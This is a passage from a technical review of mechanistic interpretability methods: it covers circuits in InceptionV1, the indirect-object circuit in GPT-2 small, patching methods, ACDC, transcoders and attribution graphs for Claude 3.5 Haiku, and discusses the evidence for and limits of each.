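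This account is slightly simplified. InceptionV1 performs this step as two convolutions with a ReLU between them, and Olah and colleagues multiplied the convolutions together, ignoring the ReLU. They also didn't understand the role of many smaller weights.

Some of the traced circuits span several layers. In one, separate groups of neurons detect dog heads facing left and right, each group inhibits the other, and a later neuron responds to both orientations. In another, a neuron detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, but the next layer spreads this information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This is called superposition, and it makes weights hard to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, a single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

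In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their explanation of the curve detectors by building a small network that follows the algorithm they had read from the weights. They set every weight by hand instead of training the network. When they showed drawn curves to both networks, the hand-built neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. This was an unusually demanding test because the hand-built neurons wouldn't have worked if the explanation had left out an essential step.

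This shows that the algorithm is sufficient for responding to drawn curves, but the small, unexplained weights may still give the natural neurons some rarer function. The curve circuit also stops well before the output. Later neurons for circles and spirals use the curve detectors as expected, but the rebuilding test didn't measure how much any classification depends on them.

The work was also slow, taking months when Cammarata and colleagues had expected to need a week for the ten neurons. They argue, though, that the basics of a family of neurons are usually visible at a glance. If similar neurons recur in other networks, the same work also helps explain those networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

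### A task with two names

Researchers can't trace the whole path of information through a transformer from a fixed grid of weights, because the attention heads recompute their attention weights for every input. A head may take information from the previous word in one sentence and from ten words back in another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) therefore relied mainly on interventions to study GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

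The task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in single-token names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one (e^3.56 ≈ 35).

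The measure compares only the two names. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of sentences, but the correct name's average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, perhaps because it counts any continuation other than the correct name as a mistake. The paper still uses the task because the answer is a single token and the templates vary in controlled ways.

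### Activation patching with numbers

Activation patching needs two runs, one on the original sentence above and one on a counterfactual, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". The metric in both runs is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which might be 3 in the original run and −3 in the counterfactual run.

Now run the model on the counterfactual sentence again, but replace the output of one attention head with its output from the original run. If the difference rises from −3 to 0, then

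share restored = (patched − counterfactual) / (original − counterfactual) = (0 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.5

The head restores half the difference. Had the patched run given −2.4, the share would have been 0.1.

Patching also works in the other direction, from the counterfactual run into the original, and can give a different result. If two heads do the same job, patching either one into the counterfactual run may restore much of the answer, while replacing just one in the original run may change nothing. For similar reasons, the heads' shares need not add up to one.

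Wang and colleagues mostly used a refinement of patching called path patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for everything that comes later, so an effect may pass through several other heads. In path patching, the researcher chooses a sender and a receiver, holds all the other heads at their original outputs, records what the receiver would get from the altered sender, and then reruns the model with only that input changed. This measures the sender's influence on the receiver without the effects that pass through other heads.

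They also used a different counterfactual, usually replacing the three names with unrelated random ones, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". This keeps the grammar but removes the repetition, so no single name is the right answer. If a head matters to the task, replacing its output with its output on such a sentence should lower the logit difference.

### The 26 heads

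Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and identified 26 heads in seven classes. The table below lists them roughly in the order that information passes through them.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
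| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first "John" and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the last word, pick up this signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers stop working |

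The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but each belongs to the circuit only at a particular position in the sentence. The circuit contains 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position.

To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name's position, multiplied it by the matrices that determine what a head copies, and converted the result into logits with the unembedding matrix. For all three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they ran the same test on the negative name movers with the sign of the matrices reversed, the figure was 98%. It is unclear why a model would have negative name movers, but the researchers speculate that these heads make the prediction less confident and so reduce the loss when it is wrong.

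What the S-inhibition heads send was less obvious. It could be the name "John", or the position of the first "John", or both. Wang and colleagues separated the possibilities by patching in these heads' outputs from altered sentences in which the name, the position or both pointed to something else. The resulting logit differences were:

| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
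|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal alone makes the model prefer "John", but inverting the name signal alone does not. The six results fit the formula 2.31p + 0.99t fairly well, where p is the position signal (1 or −1) and t is the name signal (1, 0 or −1). So the heads mainly signal a position in the sentence. The position seems to be relative, because lengthening the opening phrase barely changed the logit difference.

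This explanation goes beyond the obvious summary of the task, which is to find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. It is still incomplete, because the circuit consists of attention heads and depends on other parts of the model that nobody has explained. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running when they tested the circuit. Disabling most of these layers one at a time did little harm, but the model could not perform the task when they disabled all the MLPs after the first.

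### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Such backups make it easy for a researcher to miss part of a circuit. Wang and colleagues suspect that they result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but didn't test this.

They proposed three measures for the circuit as a whole. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference when only the given heads operate. They disable a head by replacing its output with its average output over the random-name sentences built from the same template.

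Faithfulness compares the circuit's performance with the full model's. The gap |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave things out. Suppose a model contains two separate mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with one of them is perfectly faithful. To expose the omission, disable that mechanism in both the circuit and the model: the circuit fails, but the model continues to work. Completeness therefore requires

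|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

to be small for every set of heads K in the circuit. There are far too many sets to try them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small values, but a search that added heads to K one at a time, looking for trouble, found gaps of up to 3.09. That is 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit clearly fails the test. The offending sets mixed heads from different classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't explain them.

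Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter in some situation. A head passes the test if there is a set K of other heads in the circuit such that removing the head as well as K changes the circuit's performance, compared with removing K alone. Every head passed, but for some the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

They also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model picks the name that hasn't been repeated, then repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about "John" instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this without the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary" as well as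 to the second "John", which the circuit had not covered.

### Automating the search

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the repeated patching. The researcher still chooses the task, the counterfactual inputs and the size of the units, such as attention heads and MLPs. The model is then represented as a graph with these units as nodes and an edge from each node to every later node that reads its output from the residual stream.

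ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output, disabling one edge at a time. To disable an edge, it gives the receiving node the sender's activation from the counterfactual run. It then measures the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and those of the full model. If the divergence grows by less than a threshold, the edge stays disabled. With a threshold of 0.01, for example, ACDC removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence from 0.200 to 0.205, but keeps it if the divergence would rise to 0.250.

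One test task used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next two digits should be greater than 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the circuit included all five component types they had described.

The algorithm was less reliable elsewhere. Its results depended heavily on the counterfactual inputs and the measure of performance, and it tended to miss the negative name movers, which appeared only at very low thresholds. Circuits found by hand are also an imperfect standard for judging it. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges in the indirect-object circuit, and they expect such circuits to include unnecessary edges and miss important ones.

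### Estimating the effect of a patch

ACDC needs a new run of the model for every edge it tests, and both the number of edges and the cost of a run grow with the size of the model. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all the effects at once:

estimated change in M = (z′ − z) · ∇M(z)

Here M is the measure, such as the logit difference; z is an activation in the original run; z′ is the same activation in the counterfactual run; and ∇M(z) is the gradient of M at z. Computing all the activations and gradients takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

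TCAV's derivative has the same form, with a CAV in place of z′ − z. Because z′ − z keeps its length, while a CAV is scaled to length one, attribution patching estimates the size of an effect. But like TCAV, it relies on a derivative, which is a good approximation only for small changes, and swapping in an activation from another sentence may be a large change.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored edges in this way. On one task, their estimates only weakly matched the results of actual patching (R² = 0.27) and, judging by the fitted line, were about twice as large as they should have been. Still, the method recovered the hand-made circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. This may be because choosing the top edges requires only a rough ranking. Syed and colleagues recommend using attribution patching first and then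 running ACDC on what remains. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead proposes a second-order correction to the estimate.

The worst errors occur when the gradient is zero. Suppose M equals z up to a value of 1 and stays at 1 after that. If z is 3 in the original run and 0 in the counterfactual run, patching lowers M from 1 to 0. The gradient at z = 3 is zero, so the estimated change is also zero.

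Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, deal with this by averaging gradients at several points between the two runs, a technique called integrated gradients. With m steps, the estimate becomes

(z′ − z) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇M(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1 to m

In the example, five steps place z at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so its average is 0.2 and the estimated change is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. The true change is −1, and the estimate approaches it as the number of steps grows. In practice, Hanna and colleagues blend the token embeddings of the two sentences and run the model on each blend. They found five steps sufficient.

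They also judged circuits by their faithfulness rather than by how many components they shared with a hand-made circuit. Faithfulness is (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's performance and b and b′ are the full model's performance on the original and counterfactual inputs. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, integrated gradients gave circuits at least as faithful as those from plain attribution patching, though circuits based on actual patching were sometimes more faithful than both. Circuits from both gradient methods shared many components with the hand-made ones even where their faithfulness differed, so a large overlap didn't guarantee that a circuit was faithful.

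### Objections to the results

One objection is that the circuit researchers find depends partly on which counterfactual they choose and how they disable components. In two toy transformers built to follow known algorithms, Conmy and colleagues got poor results when ACDC replaced activations with those from another input, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it set activations to zero. In GPT-2 small, however, Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set activations to zero. Doing so removes a head's average output, which may contain something that later layers rely on.

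The choice of average also affects which heads seem important. Every sentence in the indirect-object dataset repeats a name, so averaging over that dataset would preserve the fact of repetition, and heads that detect it could seem unimportant. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. This average still preserves anything common to both sets of sentences, such as their grammar, so the method could also miss heads that detect those features.

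A reasonable reply is that any causal effect depends on what one compares it with. Replacing the second "John" with "Sally" tests which components detect the repetition, while replacing it with "Mary" tests which components pick one name over the other. The two experiments can give different circuits and both be right. When researchers disable components, activations from real inputs, or averages over such inputs, are easier to defend than zeros, which the model may never encounter. Hanna and colleagues expect real activations and averages to give similar results, though they didn't compare them. This reply answers the objection only if researchers state the comparison along with the circuit, because a claim about "the circuit for indirect objects" is too broad without it.

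The objection that several circuits may fit equally well is harder to answer, and Wang and colleagues supplied the best example themselves. They built a simpler circuit with 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. Its performance differed from the full model's by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit, so the smaller circuit is at least as good by faithfulness alone.

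Automated searches can have the same problem. If either of two edges is enough on its own, ACDC can drop the one it tests first and must then keep the other, so the result depends on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues report one task in which the order affected the results.

Completeness was meant to settle such cases, and it partly does. Disabling random sets or whole classes of heads revealed large gaps in the 13-head circuit but not in the 26-head one, though the targeted search found similarly large gaps in both. Another safeguard is to run the circuit search on a network that cannot do the task. Conmy and colleagues did this by resetting networks' weights, and ACDC's circuits matched the trained networks much better than the reset ones. Some rival methods also fit the reset networks, which suggests that they can find circuits that don't exist.

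The model may also actually contain several adequate circuits. GPT-2 small has backup heads, so more than one set of heads can move the name. If so, the mistake is to present one sufficient set as the whole mechanism. The claims about individual components are better supported than the claims about which heads belong to the circuit. The evidence that the three name movers copy names comes from their weights and attention as well as from patching, and it would hold whether the full list had 13 heads or 26.

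### What pictures and sentences made possible

The curve studies depended on properties of images. Pixels vary continuously, so an optimiser can synthesise an image that excites a neuron. A researcher can rotate a photograph by a few degrees or draw a curve with a slightly larger radius. Weights in a convolutional network also share the image's spatial layout, so a grid of them could look like a curve.

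No word lies halfway between "John" and "Sally", so Hanna and colleagues had to blend embeddings instead of text. But sentences can be aligned exactly, as patching requires. Because every name, place and object was one token long, Wang and colleagues could exchange or average activations position by position within a template.

Text models also have labels for their outputs. Wang and colleagues could use the unembedding matrix to read what a name mover writes. A curve detector writes to a layer with no vocabulary, which is partly why someone had to sort 800 images by hand. The answer in the text task was also a single token, so subtracting two logits was enough to measure performance.

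The search methods are less tied to text. ACDC and attribution patching don't require the inputs to be sentences, and an image classifier also has logits to measure. The main difficulty is finding matched pairs of images.

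## Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for choosing between two names consists only of attention heads and doesn't explain the MLP layers. An attribution graph covers the MLP layers too, because its nodes are features. It shows which features were active on one prompt and how much each contributed to later features and to the output. The features are labeled, so a person can read the steps of the circuit as concepts.

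Sparse-autoencoder features were the obvious candidates for nodes, but they are hard to connect. Suppose a feature before an MLP layer responds to Polish surnames, and patching shows that it helps to activate a second feature after the layer. The signal between them passes through many neurons, each with its own non-linear function, so patching on one sentence doesn't show whether English surnames would also have activated the second feature, or whether Polish surnames always do. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use this example to argue for replacing the MLP layer itself with something sparse.

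### Transcoders

Their replacement is a transcoder:

encoder: z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

decoder: TC(x) = W_d z + b_d

training loss: ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the input to the MLP layer, and z holds the activations of the features, which usually far outnumber the entries of x. The equations are almost the same as a sparse autoencoder's, but the first term of the loss compares the transcoder's output with the layer's output instead of with x, so a transcoder can replace the layer's computation.

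Each feature has an encoder vector e, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the residual stream. If feature i is in an earlier layer than feature j, its direct contribution to j at the same token position is

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The first factor depends on the prompt, and the second is a fixed number that a researcher can calculate from the weights without running the model. With autoencoder features, the connection through an MLP layer has no such fixed factor.

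The same calculation works for words. Taking the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with every token embedding in the vocabulary shows which tokens activate the feature most directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly endings of Polish and other European surnames.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested this approach by interpreting features without looking at any text that activated them. For a feature in layer 8, they traced contributions back to first-layer features whose top tokens were semicolons, years such as 1973, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in academic citations. When they then looked at the text, the examples that activated the feature most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Hiding the text guards against the common mistake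 of deciding what a feature means from its examples and then noticing only the connections that fit.

Transcoders seem to perform about as well as autoencoders. When the researchers blindly rated 50 features of each kind from Pythia-410M, they saw a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features. In three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also preserved the model's predictions at least as well for a given number of active features. That second comparison may be biased towards transcoders, because the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and then used it for both.

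They also studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", a task for which earlier researchers had described a circuit. The transcoder analysis supported the earlier finding that one attention head in layer 9 passes information about the starting year to the MLP in layer 10. It also suggested how that MLP uses the information. The three features that varied most across prompts each fired for starting years in a certain range and raised the logits of later years. When the researchers kept only a few features or neurons and turned off the rest, features did better than an equal number of neurons as long as fewer than 24 were kept. Adding the 24th feature, which raised the logits of all years about equally, made performance much worse. Even the complete transcoder didn't match the original layer, so this simple account is only approximate.

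### Features that write to many layers

A transcoder covers one layer, but models often represent the same thing in several layers. When Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a separate transcoder for each layer to trace the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" in *Circuit Tracing*, one path ran through seven Copenhagen features in a row. Such chains make a graph longer, and a single missing feature breaks the path.

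They therefore used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

aˡ = JumpReLU(Wₑˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σₖ W_dᵏ→ˡ aᵏ, for k = 1 to l

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. The output ŷˡ estimates what the MLP in layer l produces, using features from layer l and all earlier layers. Training reduces the reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features. In the Copenhagen example, the repeated features collapsed into the first layer, and the average path from input to output shrank from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

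Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million.

### Building a graph for one prompt

Replacing every MLP layer with the transcoder's estimate gives a model that uses features in place of neurons. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* calls this the full replacement model. Its errors grow from layer to layer, so its answer often differs from the original model's.

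To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record what each MLP layer produces, and add an error term to correct any difference between that and the transcoder's estimate. They also record the attention weights and the divisors the model uses to rescale its vectors, and hold both fixed. The local replacement model then reproduces the original's output exactly. Its only non-linear steps are the features' thresholds, and everything between one feature and the next is multiplication and addition.

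This makes the edges simple to compute. For a source feature s and a target feature t,

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w is the virtual weight, the combined strength of all the direct routes from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. Some routes stay at one token position. Others run through attention heads. If the only route goes through a head that gives the source's position an attention weight of 0.5, and the decoder vector, after passing through the head's matrices, has a dot product of 0.6 with the target's encoder vector, then w = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

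Token embeddings and error terms also send edges to features. The input to a feature is the sum of all the edges that arrive at it, as in this small example:

| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier feature | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Token embedding | | | 0.5 |
| Error term | | | −0.1 |
| Total input | | | 1.0 |

If the target's threshold is below 1.0, its activation is 1.0, and that number goes into the formula for its own outgoing edges. A researcher can also use the graph to predict what happens if the earlier feature's activation is changed from 2.0 to −2.0: its contribution becomes −0.6, the total falls to −0.2 and the target switches off. This prediction assumes that the error term stays at −0.1, but in the original model, whatever the transcoder missed might change too.

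A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total arriving at each node. In the example, the earlier feature supplies 0.6 of 1.2, or 50%, the token 42% and the error term 8%. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length is

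B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If the target node supplies 40% of what reaches the output, the earlier feature has an influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 along this path. The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then drop the weakest edges. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges.

The remaining graph can still include hundreds of nodes, many of which have similar roles. In one prompt about a "Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to different forms of the word "digital", but only the word's initial D mattered for building the acronym. The researchers group such features by hand into supernodes. They tried to automate this but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

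Finally, they test the graph on the original model by changing the activations of a group of features, often to a negative multiple of their original values, and looking at the effect on other features and on the output. This resembles activation patching, but the units are labelled features.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Haiku. Its first example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

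The graph contains both a longer and a shorter path from Dallas to "Austin". On the longer path, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital" because these features raise the logits of capital cities. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". On the shorter path, positive edges lead from the Dallas features to "Austin" without going through Texas.

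Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before they measured any interventions. They then inhibited one group at a time:

| Inhibited group | Effect on other features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas and "say Austin" fall, "say a capital" hardly changes | Other state capitals |
| Capital | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" fall, Texas hardly changes | |
| Say a capital | | Words that are not capitals |

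For the most informative test, the researchers traced a second prompt, with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found a matching graph with features for California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

Inhibition alone could have changed the answer by damaging the model. Damage is a much harder explanation to defend when a swap produces the capital of the substituted state, since the word "California" was nowhere in the prompt. The swap is good evidence that Haiku can use an intermediate representation of the state to choose the capital, but weaker evidence about how much of the original answer came from that step rather than the direct link. Researchers often have to set the injected features well above their usual activations to change an answer. Lindsey and colleagues also replaced Texas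 with places other than US states, and some of those swaps needed stronger injections.

Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention fixed in both, and the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from the same weights they used to draw the edge. If inhibiting Dallas features lowers the activity of Texas features, this may confirm little more than that the edge was calculated correctly. The change in the final answer is a real test because it depends on later steps in the original model.

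### How well the replacement fits

Error terms guarantee that the local replacement model's output matches the original model's, so the match doesn't measure the quality of the features. The full replacement model gives a better indication. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, it chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues included only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions didn't inflate the figure.

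That result is for the small model, whose largest dictionary had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 active features per token. Haiku's error was 21.7%, with 235 active features per token, so the larger model was harder to replace.

A replacement model can also match the original's output while computing it differently. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes inside the local replacement model and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over several layers. When they switched off individual features in the original model, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graphs predicted. The graphs therefore seem fairly good at identifying which features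 influence which others, but much less reliable for predicting exact effects many layers away.

Lindsey and colleagues, who developed the method, roughly estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter. Even in their study of rhyming poems, one of the successful topics, they found features for a planned rhyme in about half the poems they looked at. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned the rhyme, or the dictionary may have had no features for the words it planned.

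### Attention without an explanation

Holding the attention weights fixed keeps the edges simple, but the graph then can't explain why a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but omits the more interesting step, in which an attention head attended to the word after the previous "Aunt", as induction heads do. Researchers had already explained this behaviour with older methods, so in this case the new method explains less.

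Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Haiku is asked what year the Second World War ended and 1945 is option B, it answers "B". The graph shows that "B" came from the letter next to the right option, but not how the model recognised that option as right. The researchers had to search by hand to find three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions confirmed that these features matter.

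Part of the difficulty is the number of feature pairs. Without the rescaling, a head's attention score for two positions has the form xᵢᵀMxⱼ, where M is a fixed matrix, so it depends on pairs of features, one from each position. With 235 active features at each position, a single head could have about 55,000 pairs. Several heads may also jointly perform one function, in which case studying each one separately could be misleading.

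In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 paper by Kamath and colleagues on tracing attention and plan to add their own approach, but their software still holds attention fixed.

### Errors and missing features

An error term has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one. In one example, a user asks Haiku for a program that steals passwords, and disguises the request by scrambling its spelling and capitalization. Haiku refuses, but almost all the graph's nodes at the scrambled words are error terms, so there is no way to trace what led to the refusal.

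Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure this problem. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is stricter and counts only the influence that can be traced back to the tokens. For one prompt in the 18-layer model, separate transcoders for each layer and a cross-layer transcoder had similar completeness scores, 0.78 and 0.80, but their replacement scores were 0.37 and 0.61. A small error at every step can break most of the paths even when each node looks well explained.

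Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both models are probably much easier to replace than Haiku, so these scores don't show that the problem is solved. Their dictionaries also capture only 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs.

Graphs also leave out inactive features, and sometimes a feature matters because something has switched it off. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for familiar names. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that the "can't answer" features are missing from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing this prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Such a comparison requires a matched pair of prompts and some idea of what to compare, whereas the method's main attraction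 is that a researcher can start without a hypothesis.

### Another dictionary, another graph

The features in a graph come from one training run. The transcoder starts from random weights, and any sparse set of directions that reproduces the MLP outputs gives a low loss. One run might learn a single feature for American cities, while another might learn one for New York, one for Los Angeles and one for all other American cities, and both could fit equally well. Ameisen and colleagues mention this "lack of canonicalization" as a known weakness of sparse autoencoders, and nothing in a transcoder's loss removes it.

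To study the effect of dictionary size, they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and features became narrower as the dictionary grew. Larger dictionaries therefore reduce the errors but split concepts into more pieces. One proposed remedy is the "Matryoshka" autoencoder, which is meant to let broad and narrow features coexist.

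For the Dallas prompt, this means that the exact number of Texas features matters little. One of them responds to law and government in Texas, a distinction irrelevant to the question. The claim that Haiku represents Texas at all is safer, because it rests on a whole group of features and on the answer "Sacramento", which came from the original model. A direct check would be to train a second dictionary from a different random start, trace the same prompts and see whether the grouped graphs agree.

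The type of transcoder also matters. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the method on a small model that computes logical functions by known steps. A cross-layer transcoder could produce the right output while replacing a calculation with several steps by a sum of one-step calculations, so the intermediate steps were lost. Common sparsity penalties encourage this, presumably because one feature that writes to many layers incurs a smaller penalty than a chain of active features. The paper also reports preliminary evidence from real language models, where single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes produced sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

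Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar in the Copenhagen example. With separate transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark appeared to reinforce each other from layer to layer, but the cross-layer graph did not show this. This kind of mistake leaves steps out, so it is unlikely to have added the Texas step to the Dallas graph. But it could make the direct link from Dallas to Austin look stronger than it is.

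### Open tools and tests on known mechanisms

Anthropic has not released its training software or Haiku's weights, so other researchers have had to test the method on smaller, open models. In 2025, Hanna and others released *circuit-tracer*, a library that uses a model and a set of trained transcoders to compute and display the attribution graph. Users can also set features to new values to see how the output changes. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, version 0.2.0 added support for cross-layer transcoders, and ready-made ones are available for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind also jointly published replications and extensions.

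Training a dictionary is the step that takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor. For the 9-billion-parameter version and 5 million features, they estimate about 3,844 hours. Draye and colleagues used *CLT-Forge*, a library for training these dictionaries, to train one for Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, about a million in total. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s. Compression reduced the storage needed for the model's activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4.

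Researchers can test an attribution graph by comparing it with a mechanism they already understand. Dunefsky and colleagues used the "greater-than" task to test single-layer transcoders this way, and Draye and colleagues cite a 2025 replication by Merullo and colleagues that used cross-layer transcoders. Agreement on such tasks is reassuring, but knowing the expected circuit may also make it easier for a researcher to choose and group the right features. The toy model with known steps is a stricter test, and it exposed a failure.

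### What the method takes from text

As with patching, nothing in the formula for an edge depends on words. The dictionaries and their labels do.

Draye and colleagues trained their Llama dictionary on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Ameisen and colleagues used about 3 billion tokens of pretraining data for the 18-layer model and about 16 billion of mixed pretraining and finetuning data for Haiku. They treat both as language models whose inputs are words, pieces of words and special characters, so these dictionaries presumably learned from text alone. If scrambled spelling can turn most of a graph into error terms, activations from a photograph could easily do the same.

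The labels for Haiku's features also come from text. To name a feature, the researchers looked at passages that activated it, taken from public text collections that included web text and conversations with chatbots, and at the words whose logits it raised or lowered. They sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable. One feature described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* responds to words for "capital" in Turkish, Hindi, Indonesian and German, so a single label can cover words with very different spellings. But researchers can't tell from text alone whether the feature would also respond to a picture of a capitol building.

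Even within text, feature labels based on examples can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and saw exactly when each feature was active. This revealed mistakes in labels they had based on ordinary passages. They had thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Most concepts can't be checked this way because there is no complete list of cases.

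A text prompt also makes both ends of the graph easy to read, because paths begin and end at words. In an attribution graph with image tokens, many paths would begin at vectors that don't match any vocabulary entry. Listing the tokens that most directly activate a feature, as Dunefsky and colleagues did for the Polish surnames, would show only the feature's connections to words in such a graph.

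## Concepts shared by images and captions in CLIP

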